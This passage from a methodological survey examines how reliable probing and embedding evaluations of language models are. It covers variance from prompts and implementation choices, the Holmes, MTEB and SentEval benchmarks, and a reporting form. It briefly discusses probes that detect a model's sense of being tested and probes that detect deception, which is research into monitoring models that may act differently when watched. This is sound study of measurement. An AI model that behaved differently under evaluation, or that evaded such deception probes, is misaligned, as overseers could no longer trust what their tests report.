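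A correlation over four models can easily arise by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 texts into halves and computed each prompt pair's trend in each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so most of the differences between prompt pairs don't come from the choice of texts.

The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one prompt pair and one sample of texts, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. The model×prompt component was 13.4 times as large as the model×text component, so an unlimited number of texts would raise the coefficient only to 0.021. An unlimited number of prompt pairs, with the study's number of texts, would raise it to 0.54.

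The coefficient is low because the prompt pairs ranked the models differently, rather than simply raising every model's score and leaving the ranking the same. The smallest model came first for 11 pairs and the largest for 14. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and near 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.066. More texts would average out random noise, but not this disagreement between pairs. A study with one prompt pair and thousands of texts would therefore report its ranking with narrow error bars, and another pair could produce a different ranking with equally narrow ones.

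The directions also changed with the prompt pair. Averaged over ten models from four families, the cosine between two directions was 0.9995 when they were built from the same prompt pair with different task texts, and 0.37 when they were built from different pairs.

Each announcement of a test appears in six of the 36 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent prompts. If a model responds oddly to one announcement, all six pairs are affected. The coefficient for the full set of pairs was 0.257 when the analysis accounted for this, compared with 0.629 when it treated the pairs as independent.

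### Choices that papers don't state

Noël also tried to reproduce the published method, but the descriptions left open which layers to include when looking for the highest score, whether to leave out blank tokens and the marker at the start of the input, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the description, and ran a separate analysis with the version as an extra facet. The version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. The coefficient was 0.526 for a fixed version and 0.041 when the analysis generalised over versions.

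The 27.5% depends on which 12 versions Noël chose to write, and other teams might never use some of them. But some of these choices matter in practice. During the project, saving a file changed its line-break format, and the direction of a main result reversed.

The code released with Manek's study formats the prompt in two ways and doesn't record which one produced the published results. The published score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model is 0.211. A control direction built with scrambled labels averages 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other, so whether the model clearly beats the control depends on the format.

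Details like these could explain some of the gaps between semantic studies, such as the one for English BERT that Periti and Tahmasebi could not explain. Nobody has shown that they explain that particular gap.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

A model's sense of being tested concerns the model's situation, unlike the standard semantic properties that probes test, which concern what a word or sentence means. A classifier that only counted words also separated the labelled texts with an AUC of 0.993, so a direction that only reflects the format of the text could score well.

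The 0.8% comes from only four models of one family, and Noël designed the prompts to differ. Noël argues that the prompts are no more varied than those used in the field, because two published correlations with opposite signs, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, both fall within the range of the 36 pairs. This is weak evidence, because the range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes almost every possible correlation and the two studies tested different sets of models.

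Repeating the analysis on other models is more informative. The model's share was 3.2% for six sizes of Qwen3 and 13.1% for four sizes of OLMo-2. In both families, the model×prompt component was still larger than both the model component and the model×text component, but the model's share varied by a factor of 16.

The share of a score that comes from the model also depends on which models are compared. When Noël added the SmolLM2 family, the coefficient for ranking model families with one prompt pair rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. It rose because the SmolLM2 models are all small, which made the differences between families larger, and not because the measurement had improved.

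Few studies include enough models to estimate a coefficient precisely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed models with four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model as it carries out a task). Its coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from worthless to quite reliable. Dropping one benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58.

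Small studies can also produce an apparent interaction by chance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) checks for this by running its analysis on synthetic data in which all five ways of measuring preferences reflect the same underlying preferences. Any disagreement between the five measurements in that data must come from noise or the method of analysis.

Prompts don't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and concluded that they contributed little variance, even counting their interaction with the model. But the study was measuring the material that the models rated rather than the models themselves, so the result doesn't show that model rankings are stable across prompts.

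### Has anyone done this for measures of meaning?

Limited searches found no study that measures how much of the variance in transformers' semantic probe scores or word similarity scores comes from the model, how much from the extraction configuration and how much from the test items. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that researchers examined the reliability of such tests by repeating them under various controlled conditions. That shows how much the results vary but not which source is responsible.

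The nearest precedent is a study of older word vectors built from counts of neighbouring words. *A Large Scale Evaluation of Distributional Semantic Models* (Lapesa and Evert, 2014) tested 537,600 combinations of settings on synonym questions, word similarity and noun grouping. The settings, analysed individually and in pairs, explained 90% of the variance in scores on WordSim-353 and 86% on a list of 65 word pairs.

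The interaction between two settings, the formula for weighting the counts and the transformation applied afterwards, explained 9% of the variance in the correlations on one list and 10% on the other. The best transformation depended on the formula, so tuning one setting at a time could miss the best combination. Each combination produced only one correlation per list, so the analysis can't measure how much the choice of words matters.

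*Low-Rank Approximation of Matrices for PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2019) reports a much smaller analysis of 16 scores. The method of compressing the vectors affected word similarity scores, but the number of dimensions had no detectable effect.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed probes that detect deception in transformers. The instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training dataset and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The study analysed each language model separately, so it doesn't show how much variance the choice of model explains. The layer probably matters more for word similarity, where results depended heavily on it in Vulić and colleagues' experiments.

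Researchers could use Noël's design for semantic probing with few changes, keeping the model as the object of measurement and crossing it with carrier sentences, layers, pooling methods and groups of test words. Word similarity needs one adjustment, because Spearman's correlation is not an average of scores for individual word pairs. Researchers would have to divide the pairs into blocks, as Noël divided texts into four, and compute a correlation for each block.

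The options within a facet also have to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets this condition for prompt variants. Two carrier sentences that use "bank" in the same sense would usually meet it. WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 would not, because a model's different results on them may reflect a real difference in what its vectors capture.

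Noël's percentages and recommended number of prompts don't carry over to semantics. Noël estimates that about nine prompt pairs would bring the coefficient to 0.8 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of prompt pairs would reach 0.8 without more texts.

The finding that adding items hardly helps may not hold for other datasets either. In Noël's experiment, a single task text gave almost the same direction as the full set (a cosine of 0.99), because the task texts on both sides of each comparison were identical. In Manek's data, where the wording varied, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14.

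The choice of items also mattered in a study of sentiment. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, built sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages about the same topic. They divided the topics into two groups and compared the resulting directions in four models. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes still classified sentiment above chance in every case, so above-chance accuracy doesn't show that another sample of topics would give the same direction.

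Claims about the best layer need a similar check. Manek reported how the depth of the highest-scoring layer changes with model size. When Noël resampled the items, the position of that layer shifted across 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% at most, because many layers had nearly equal scores. Probes for linguistic properties can have the same problem. In Voita and Titov's experiments, changing only the random seed reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers.

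## What a standard evaluation would need

Many of the mismatches described so far arise because each research team designs its own protocol, so several groups have published shared benchmarks or toolkits. The most ambitious one for probing is the Holmes benchmark, which produced some of the results on architecture and instruction tuning cited above.

### How Holmes works

Waldis and colleagues collected 208 English datasets on 66 phenomena and sorted them into five types: morphology (19 datasets), syntax (75), semantics (67), reasoning (19) and discourse (28). To test a model on one dataset, a researcher takes these steps:

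1. Run the texts through the frozen model and keep the vectors from the last layer.
2. Take the vector of the relevant word, or average the vectors over a phrase or sentence.
3. Train a linear probe on 70% of the examples, passing through them 20 times, and keep the version that does best on another 10%. (If a dataset comes with its own split, that split applies instead.)
4. Score the probe on the remaining 20%. For categories the score is macro F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. For numerical labels it is Pearson's correlation.
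5. Repeat with five random seeds.

The training settings are the same for every model, including a learning rate of 0.0005. This may make the comparison unfair, because some models have much larger vector entries than others, and a rate that works well for one may work badly for another.

Waldis and colleagues ran 59 models through this procedure and ranked them by mean winning rate. FLAN-UL2, an instruction-tuned model with 20 billion parameters, came first overall, but different models led on the five types. The rankings for semantics and reasoning had a Kendall's τ of 0.58, so they ordered about 79% of model pairs the same way.

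### How reliable are the scores?

Waldis and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds. If seeds vary independently, the standard error is about 0.009 for an average over five seeds and about 0.013 for the difference between two models' averages. A lead smaller than roughly 0.025 could therefore come from the seeds alone, yet the winning rate counts every lead as a full win.

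Compression averaged 1.9, so the labels took a little over half as many bits as with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. That baseline is easy to beat when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of the labels in a two-label dataset are the same, a probe that ignores the vectors and learns only this proportion needs about 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, a compression of 2.1. Measuring compression against a code built from the label frequencies would remove this advantage.

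Waldis and colleagues found an average selectivity of 0.31, but to save time they computed it only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters. Larger models usually have longer vectors, which let a linear probe memorise more, so checking selectivity matters most for the larger models they left out.

Datasets with higher scores also tended to have higher compression (τ = 0.64) and selectivity (τ = 0.65), and Waldis and colleagues use this to justify taking the plain score as their main measure. But each point in the comparison is a dataset, averaged over models, so two models could still rank differently by score and by compression on the same dataset, as ELMo's layers did by accuracy and selectivity.

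### Testing the benchmark's choices

Testing only the last layer is the easiest choice to change. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Holmes takes about six days on one graphics processor (GPU) to produce the vectors and two more to train the probes. One pass through the model produces the vectors for every layer, so only the training time grows with the number of layers tested. Probing ten layers would take about 6 + 10 × 2 = 26 GPU days.

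FlashHolmes, the reduced version, makes this practical. It leaves out 18 datasets that require a licence and keeps one in 32 training examples, which cuts the computation to about 3% of the full benchmark's. At that rate, ten depths would take less than one GPU day. Waldis and colleagues estimate that a model's rank in FlashHolmes is usually within about 1.5 places of its rank in the full benchmark. Their estimate is 0.9 places with half the training examples and 2.6 with one in 512.

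Scores from the two versions still aren't directly comparable, because a probe trained on fewer examples usually does worse. The estimate of 1.5 places is also based on the models Waldis and colleagues tested, so a new kind of model could move further in the ranking.

Holmes covers only English, which has the most annotated data and models. Translating it would not be enough because, as Graichen and colleagues warn, direct translations of English benchmarks miss what is particular to other languages. They recommend the Spanish version of the grammar benchmark SyntaxGym as an example. It keeps phenomena that are comparable with English and adds others, such as the subjunctive.

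The categories in Holmes come mostly from the papers that supplied its data. Graichen and colleagues object that Holmes puts negation under reasoning and negative polarity items under semantics. But the appendix of the Holmes paper lists polarity items under syntax, so even specialists can differ on what a category contains. The semantics category includes word senses, metaphor and semantic roles, but also whether a sentence is passive and which words it contains, so a high semantics score could come largely from those last two.

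A more serious fault of the winning rate is that adding models can reverse the ranking of two models whose scores stay the same. The scores below are invented.

| Dataset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 88 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 85 | 84 | 72 | 65 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

If the ranking includes only A and B, A wins two of three comparisons. With all four models, A wins six of nine and B wins seven, so B ranks above A. A published winning rate therefore means little without the list of models compared, and a later study can't add a model to the ranking without the scores for each dataset.

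### Who has adopted Holmes?

Of the 337 papers on syntax that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 42 used a benchmark. Of these, 29 used BLiMP and one used Holmes. This is only weak evidence that researchers have rejected Holmes, because it came out in 2024 and the review stops in July 2025. Probing was also in decline by the time Holmes came out. The review contains 27 probing studies of encoders from 2022 and only 11 from 2023.

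Some later papers cite Holmes without running it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) sets Holmes aside because its own study concerns knowledge users can reach through prompts. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) discusses Holmes as related work but uses other tests.

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) did run FlashHolmes in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, on Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models and on compressed copies, which take up less memory. They also tested how well the models' vectors predicted the brain activity of nine people listening to stories. Compression lowered some probing scores, especially for discourse, syntax and morphology, but mostly left the brain predictions unchanged.

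The brain predictions use the best layer of each model. If the probes used the last layer, as in the original Holmes protocol, the two measurements come from different vectors, which could explain part of the contrast. Oota and colleagues also say FlashHolmes has nearly 200 datasets, but the category sizes they list add up to 208, the number in the full benchmark. To compare these scores with others, readers need to know which version produced them.

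### Other shared tools

Researchers who study sentence vectors have had shared software for longer. *SentEval* (2018) introduced scripts that download the data and run a fixed set of tasks, chosen by what seemed to be "community consensus". It also specifies simple classifiers, so that nobody can raise their score by designing a better one. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (2022) could therefore reuse the procedure with Spanish data.

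SentEval left the scoring of similarity more open. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) describes seven similarity datasets, two scored with a trained regression and five with cosine similarity, and the toolkit reports both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations for each. Researchers who follow SentEval exactly can still choose which correlation to report, which helps explain why ten papers used six scoring combinations among them.

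*MTEB* (2022) began with 58 datasets for eight kinds of task, such as retrieval and classification. It records data and software versions, publishes the result files, and accepts any program that turns a list of texts into vectors. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) concludes that one model's score is directly comparable with another's. That is right for someone choosing a finished system to use with its built-in settings. The comparison is less helpful for finding out what a network represents, because the layer and pooling method are part of the submitted program, so two entries built on the same checkpoint could differ only in pooling.

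The overall MTEB score also depends on the averaging method. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes two averages in the current English version, one over all tasks and one that averages within each type of task and then across types. Suppose a benchmark has nine retrieval tasks and one summarisation task. Model X scores 60 on every retrieval task and 30 on summarisation, while model Y scores 55 on every retrieval task and 45 on summarisation. X leads by 57 to 54 when averaging over tasks, but Y leads by 50 to 45 when averaging over types.

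The LSCD Benchmark, for changes in word meaning, fixes the dataset versions and the split of target words into training and test sets. Users still choose the layers, whether to average or join them, how to combine word pieces, and one of three distance measures. Most usefully, the benchmark scores each stage separately: comparing two uses of a word, grouping the uses into senses, and measuring the change. A single final score would not show at which stage a model loses its advantage. On a Swedish dataset, for example, Schlechtweg and colleagues found that XL-DURel was best at comparing uses but not at ranking words by change.

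In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) present Probe-Ably, a tool built to automate control tasks and comparisons across probe complexities. Three sets of vectors, two tasks, two kinds of probe and 50 settings for each already require 3 × 2 × 2 × 50 = 600 probes, and the controls double that. They advise users to trust a difference between models more if it holds at every probe complexity.

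Users give Probe-Ably vectors they have already extracted, so the software doesn't control the extraction method. Unless users provide their own control labels, Probe-Ably assigns a random label to each example, whereas Hewitt and Liang assigned one to each word. Two studies could therefore both use Probe-Ably and report selectivities that aren't comparable.

The most recent of these tools, first released in August 2026, tests whether a model separates the senses of a word without training a probe. As the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* explains, users choose a word such as "current" and collect its uses from Wikipedia articles on electricity, finance and physical geography. At every layer, the program computes a silhouette score for each use:

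s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average cosine distance to other uses from the same field, and b is the average distance to uses from another field. Suppose a use from physics has a = 0.2, and its average distance is 0.25 to the finance uses and 0.5 to the geography uses. Its score is 0.2 against finance and 0.6 against geography. The standard formula for several groups uses only the nearest other group and would give 0.2, so the toolkit compares two fields at a time.

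It also shows results for every layer and fixes the software versions, but it has no significance test or minimum number of uses. The manual defends cosine distance on the grounds that it ignores vector length, but a few large dimensions can still dominate a cosine. The separation might also come from the article's topic rather than the word's sense. A simple check would be to measure a word with one meaning, such as "year", in the same articles. If its uses separate by field almost as well as those of "current", the score mostly reflects topic.

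| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes | data, last layer, pooling, probe, seeds | other layers, other languages |
| SentEval | tasks, classifiers | extraction, choice of correlation, combining subsets |
| MTEB | data, metrics, software versions | layer, pooling, which average to quote |
| LSCD Benchmark | dataset versions, split by word, metrics | layer, pooling, distance measure |
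| Probe-Ably | probe training, range of complexities | extraction, data, type of control |
| Word-sense toolkit | extraction, distance measure, all layers reported | choice of words, sample size, significance |

### What each kind of claim requires

Studies have to match most closely when the claim is about how high a score is. Everything except the model has to be identical, including the dataset version, the number of training examples and the metric. Interpreting the score also requires reference points measured in the same way, such as the scores of an untrained copy of the model and of people. *SHELF* (2026), which presents a benchmark for bibliographic data, cites a study called HUME, in which people's average score on 16 of MTEB's datasets was close to the best model's.

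A study that ranks models needs to test them all under the same protocol, then repeat the comparison under several other protocols. Researchers should choose these protocols before seeing the results and vary only details they consider irrelevant to the claim, such as the pooling method or the wording of a prompt. The number of protocols needed depends on how much the ranking changes between them. A paper can report how often each pair of models kept the same order, along with Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the full rankings.

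Rankings should also state what kind of text the models were tested on. *SHELF* cites FinMTEB, a version of MTEB for finance, in which a model's rank on general tasks did not reliably predict its rank on financial tasks.

To compare claims about layers, researchers need a common scale, such as the layer number divided by the number of layers. They also have to agree on where counting starts. Software for a 12-layer model typically returns 13 sets of vectors, because it includes the input vectors, so the eighth set comes from layer 7. Researchers should choose the layer on data they don't use for the final score, and report the score at every layer. If resampling the test items moves the best-scoring layer from 40% to 75% of the depth, they should report "the middle and upper layers" rather than "layer 8".

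Graichen and colleagues found 56 probing studies that report where syntactic information is strongest, most often in the middle layers. If the studies had all reported numerical depths and full curves across layers, Graichen and colleagues could have averaged the results instead of sorting them under labels that each study defines differently.

### A reporting form

The form below describes an invented study that compares two invented decoders, Alder and Birch, on whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

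| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Birch's vectors separate word senses better than Alder's (a ranking) |
| Checkpoints | Alder-7B base, revision 4e1c; Birch-7B base, revision 90af; one pretraining run each |
| Input | plain text, no chat template; at least eight words before the target word |
| Vector | hidden state at the end of the layer; word pieces averaged; special tokens left out; entries standardised on 100,000 other tokens |
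| Layer | chosen on development words: 14 of 32 for Alder, 17 of 32 for Birch; input vectors count as layer 0 |
| Dataset | SenseSet 2.1, English; 4,800 training, 800 development and 2,400 test pairs; no word in more than one part |
| Probe | linear, trained on the difference between the two vectors, entry by entry and without its sign; regularisation chosen from five values on development words |
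| Controls (Alder / Birch) | random label for each pair, 50.3 / 49.8; input vectors only, 50.9 / 51.2; untrained copy, 52.0 / 52.4 |
| Metric and aggregation | accuracy for each word, then the plain average over words |
| Seeds | five for the probe; standard deviation 0.4 points |
| Result | Alder 68.9, Birch 71.5; difference 2.6, 95% interval 0.4 to 4.8 from resampling words |
| Rank stability | Birch led in seven of eight protocols (two layer rules × two ways to combine pieces × two probes) |
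| Raw scores | one row per model, protocol, seed and test pair, with the true label and predicted probability |
| Code | exact version of the program and its software libraries |

Several entries in the form limit the claim. Each model was pretrained only once, so the result applies only to these two checkpoints, and another run of the same recipe might reverse it. All eight protocols use SenseSet, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold on another dataset. Requiring eight words before the target reduces the decoders' disadvantage with early words, but it also makes the test easier than it would be on ordinary text.

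The raw scores are the most valuable entry, because they let readers redo the analysis. Readers could average over pairs instead of words, or look at rare words separately if they suspect those drive the result. The file would have 2 × 8 × 5 × 2,400 = 192,000 rows, which is small enough for any laptop. Graichen and colleagues also ask for complete reporting, after finding that many papers gave only part of their data on models and methods.

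Probe-Ably's configuration file already covers part of this form, including the size of each split, the metrics and the probe's training settings. Its listed fields don't include the checkpoint, layer or pooling method. Adding these would be a small change and would record the choices that have caused the largest differences in this area of research.

A completed form doesn't guarantee that another team will get the same result. Noël found that one written description allowed 12 versions of a procedure, and that a change in line breaks could reverse a result. The form therefore also has a field for the code.

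### The case against a single standard

Waldis and colleagues point to ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as shared resources that strongly boosted research in their fields. A standard evaluation of meaning could do the same, but it could also do harm, and some objections to it are harder to answer than others.

One objection to a standard evaluation is that any fixed protocol favours some architectures. Holmes, for example, puts decoders at a disadvantage because it reads the last layer and uses the vectors of single words, which in a decoder can't reflect later context. MTEB avoids this by letting developers submit whichever vector works best, but that favours teams with the time to tune their systems. A standard evaluation could instead require several extraction configurations and publish the results for each. The computation this takes used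 to be a good argument against it, but judging by the figures for FlashHolmes, it no longer is, at least for linear probes.

The objection that a benchmark becomes a target for training is harder to answer. A model may already have been trained on much of the test data, as Schlechtweg and colleagues found with XL-DURel. The models that Frank and Afli tested may have adapted to MTEB's wording.

Waldis and colleagues argue that Holmes stays valid even if a model has seen the test data, because instruction tuning trains a model's responses and not its internal representations directly. This argument holds only partly, because training on responses also changes internal representations, and a model might have unusually good representations of sentences it saw often in pretraining. Holmes may be safer mainly because few developers have tried to do well on it.

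New test items would help, but scores on new items can't be compared with scores on old ones. A standard evaluation would need to keep the old version for comparison and run older models on the new one, which is possible unless a model is closed and its developer has withdrawn it. Maintaining such a system also takes a lot of work. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes automated checks on the datasets and software, and procedures for accepting new tasks from outside contributors.

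Shortening a benchmark can also build in assumptions about which models matter. According to *BidirLM* (2026), the current multilingual version of MTEB was reduced from a larger collection using correlations between tasks, to preserve model rankings. If scores on two tasks used to correlate and only one task was kept, the benchmark won't show the strength of a new architecture that does well only on the other.

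The most serious objection to a standard evaluation is that it could make a poor definition of meaning permanent. If WordSim-353 had become the only accepted test, models that confuse similarity with relatedness would have kept getting the best scores. *SHELF* cites a warning by Raji and colleagues against benchmarks presented as measures of broad abilities, a description that would fit a benchmark for "semantics". It also cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which Bean and colleagues found recurring weaknesses in whether the tests measure the abilities they are named for.

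This is a strong argument against a single score for meaning, but a much weaker one against shared rules for reporting. Researchers can disagree about whether "clothes" and "closet" are similar and still record the layer, the dataset version and the answer to every item in the same way. Schlechtweg and colleagues similarly want their benchmark to standardise how researchers evaluate models of semantic change, but they consider approaches outside it equally valid, such as classifying the type of change or comparing new uses with a dictionary.

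Even a reporting form depends on some theoretical assumptions. A field for "layer" makes little sense for a prompted test, and a field for "correct label" makes sense only if there is one. Researchers who work with graded or disputed judgements would need to record each annotator's answer instead. The form can include optional fields for this, and readers can see from any blank fields what a study did not report.
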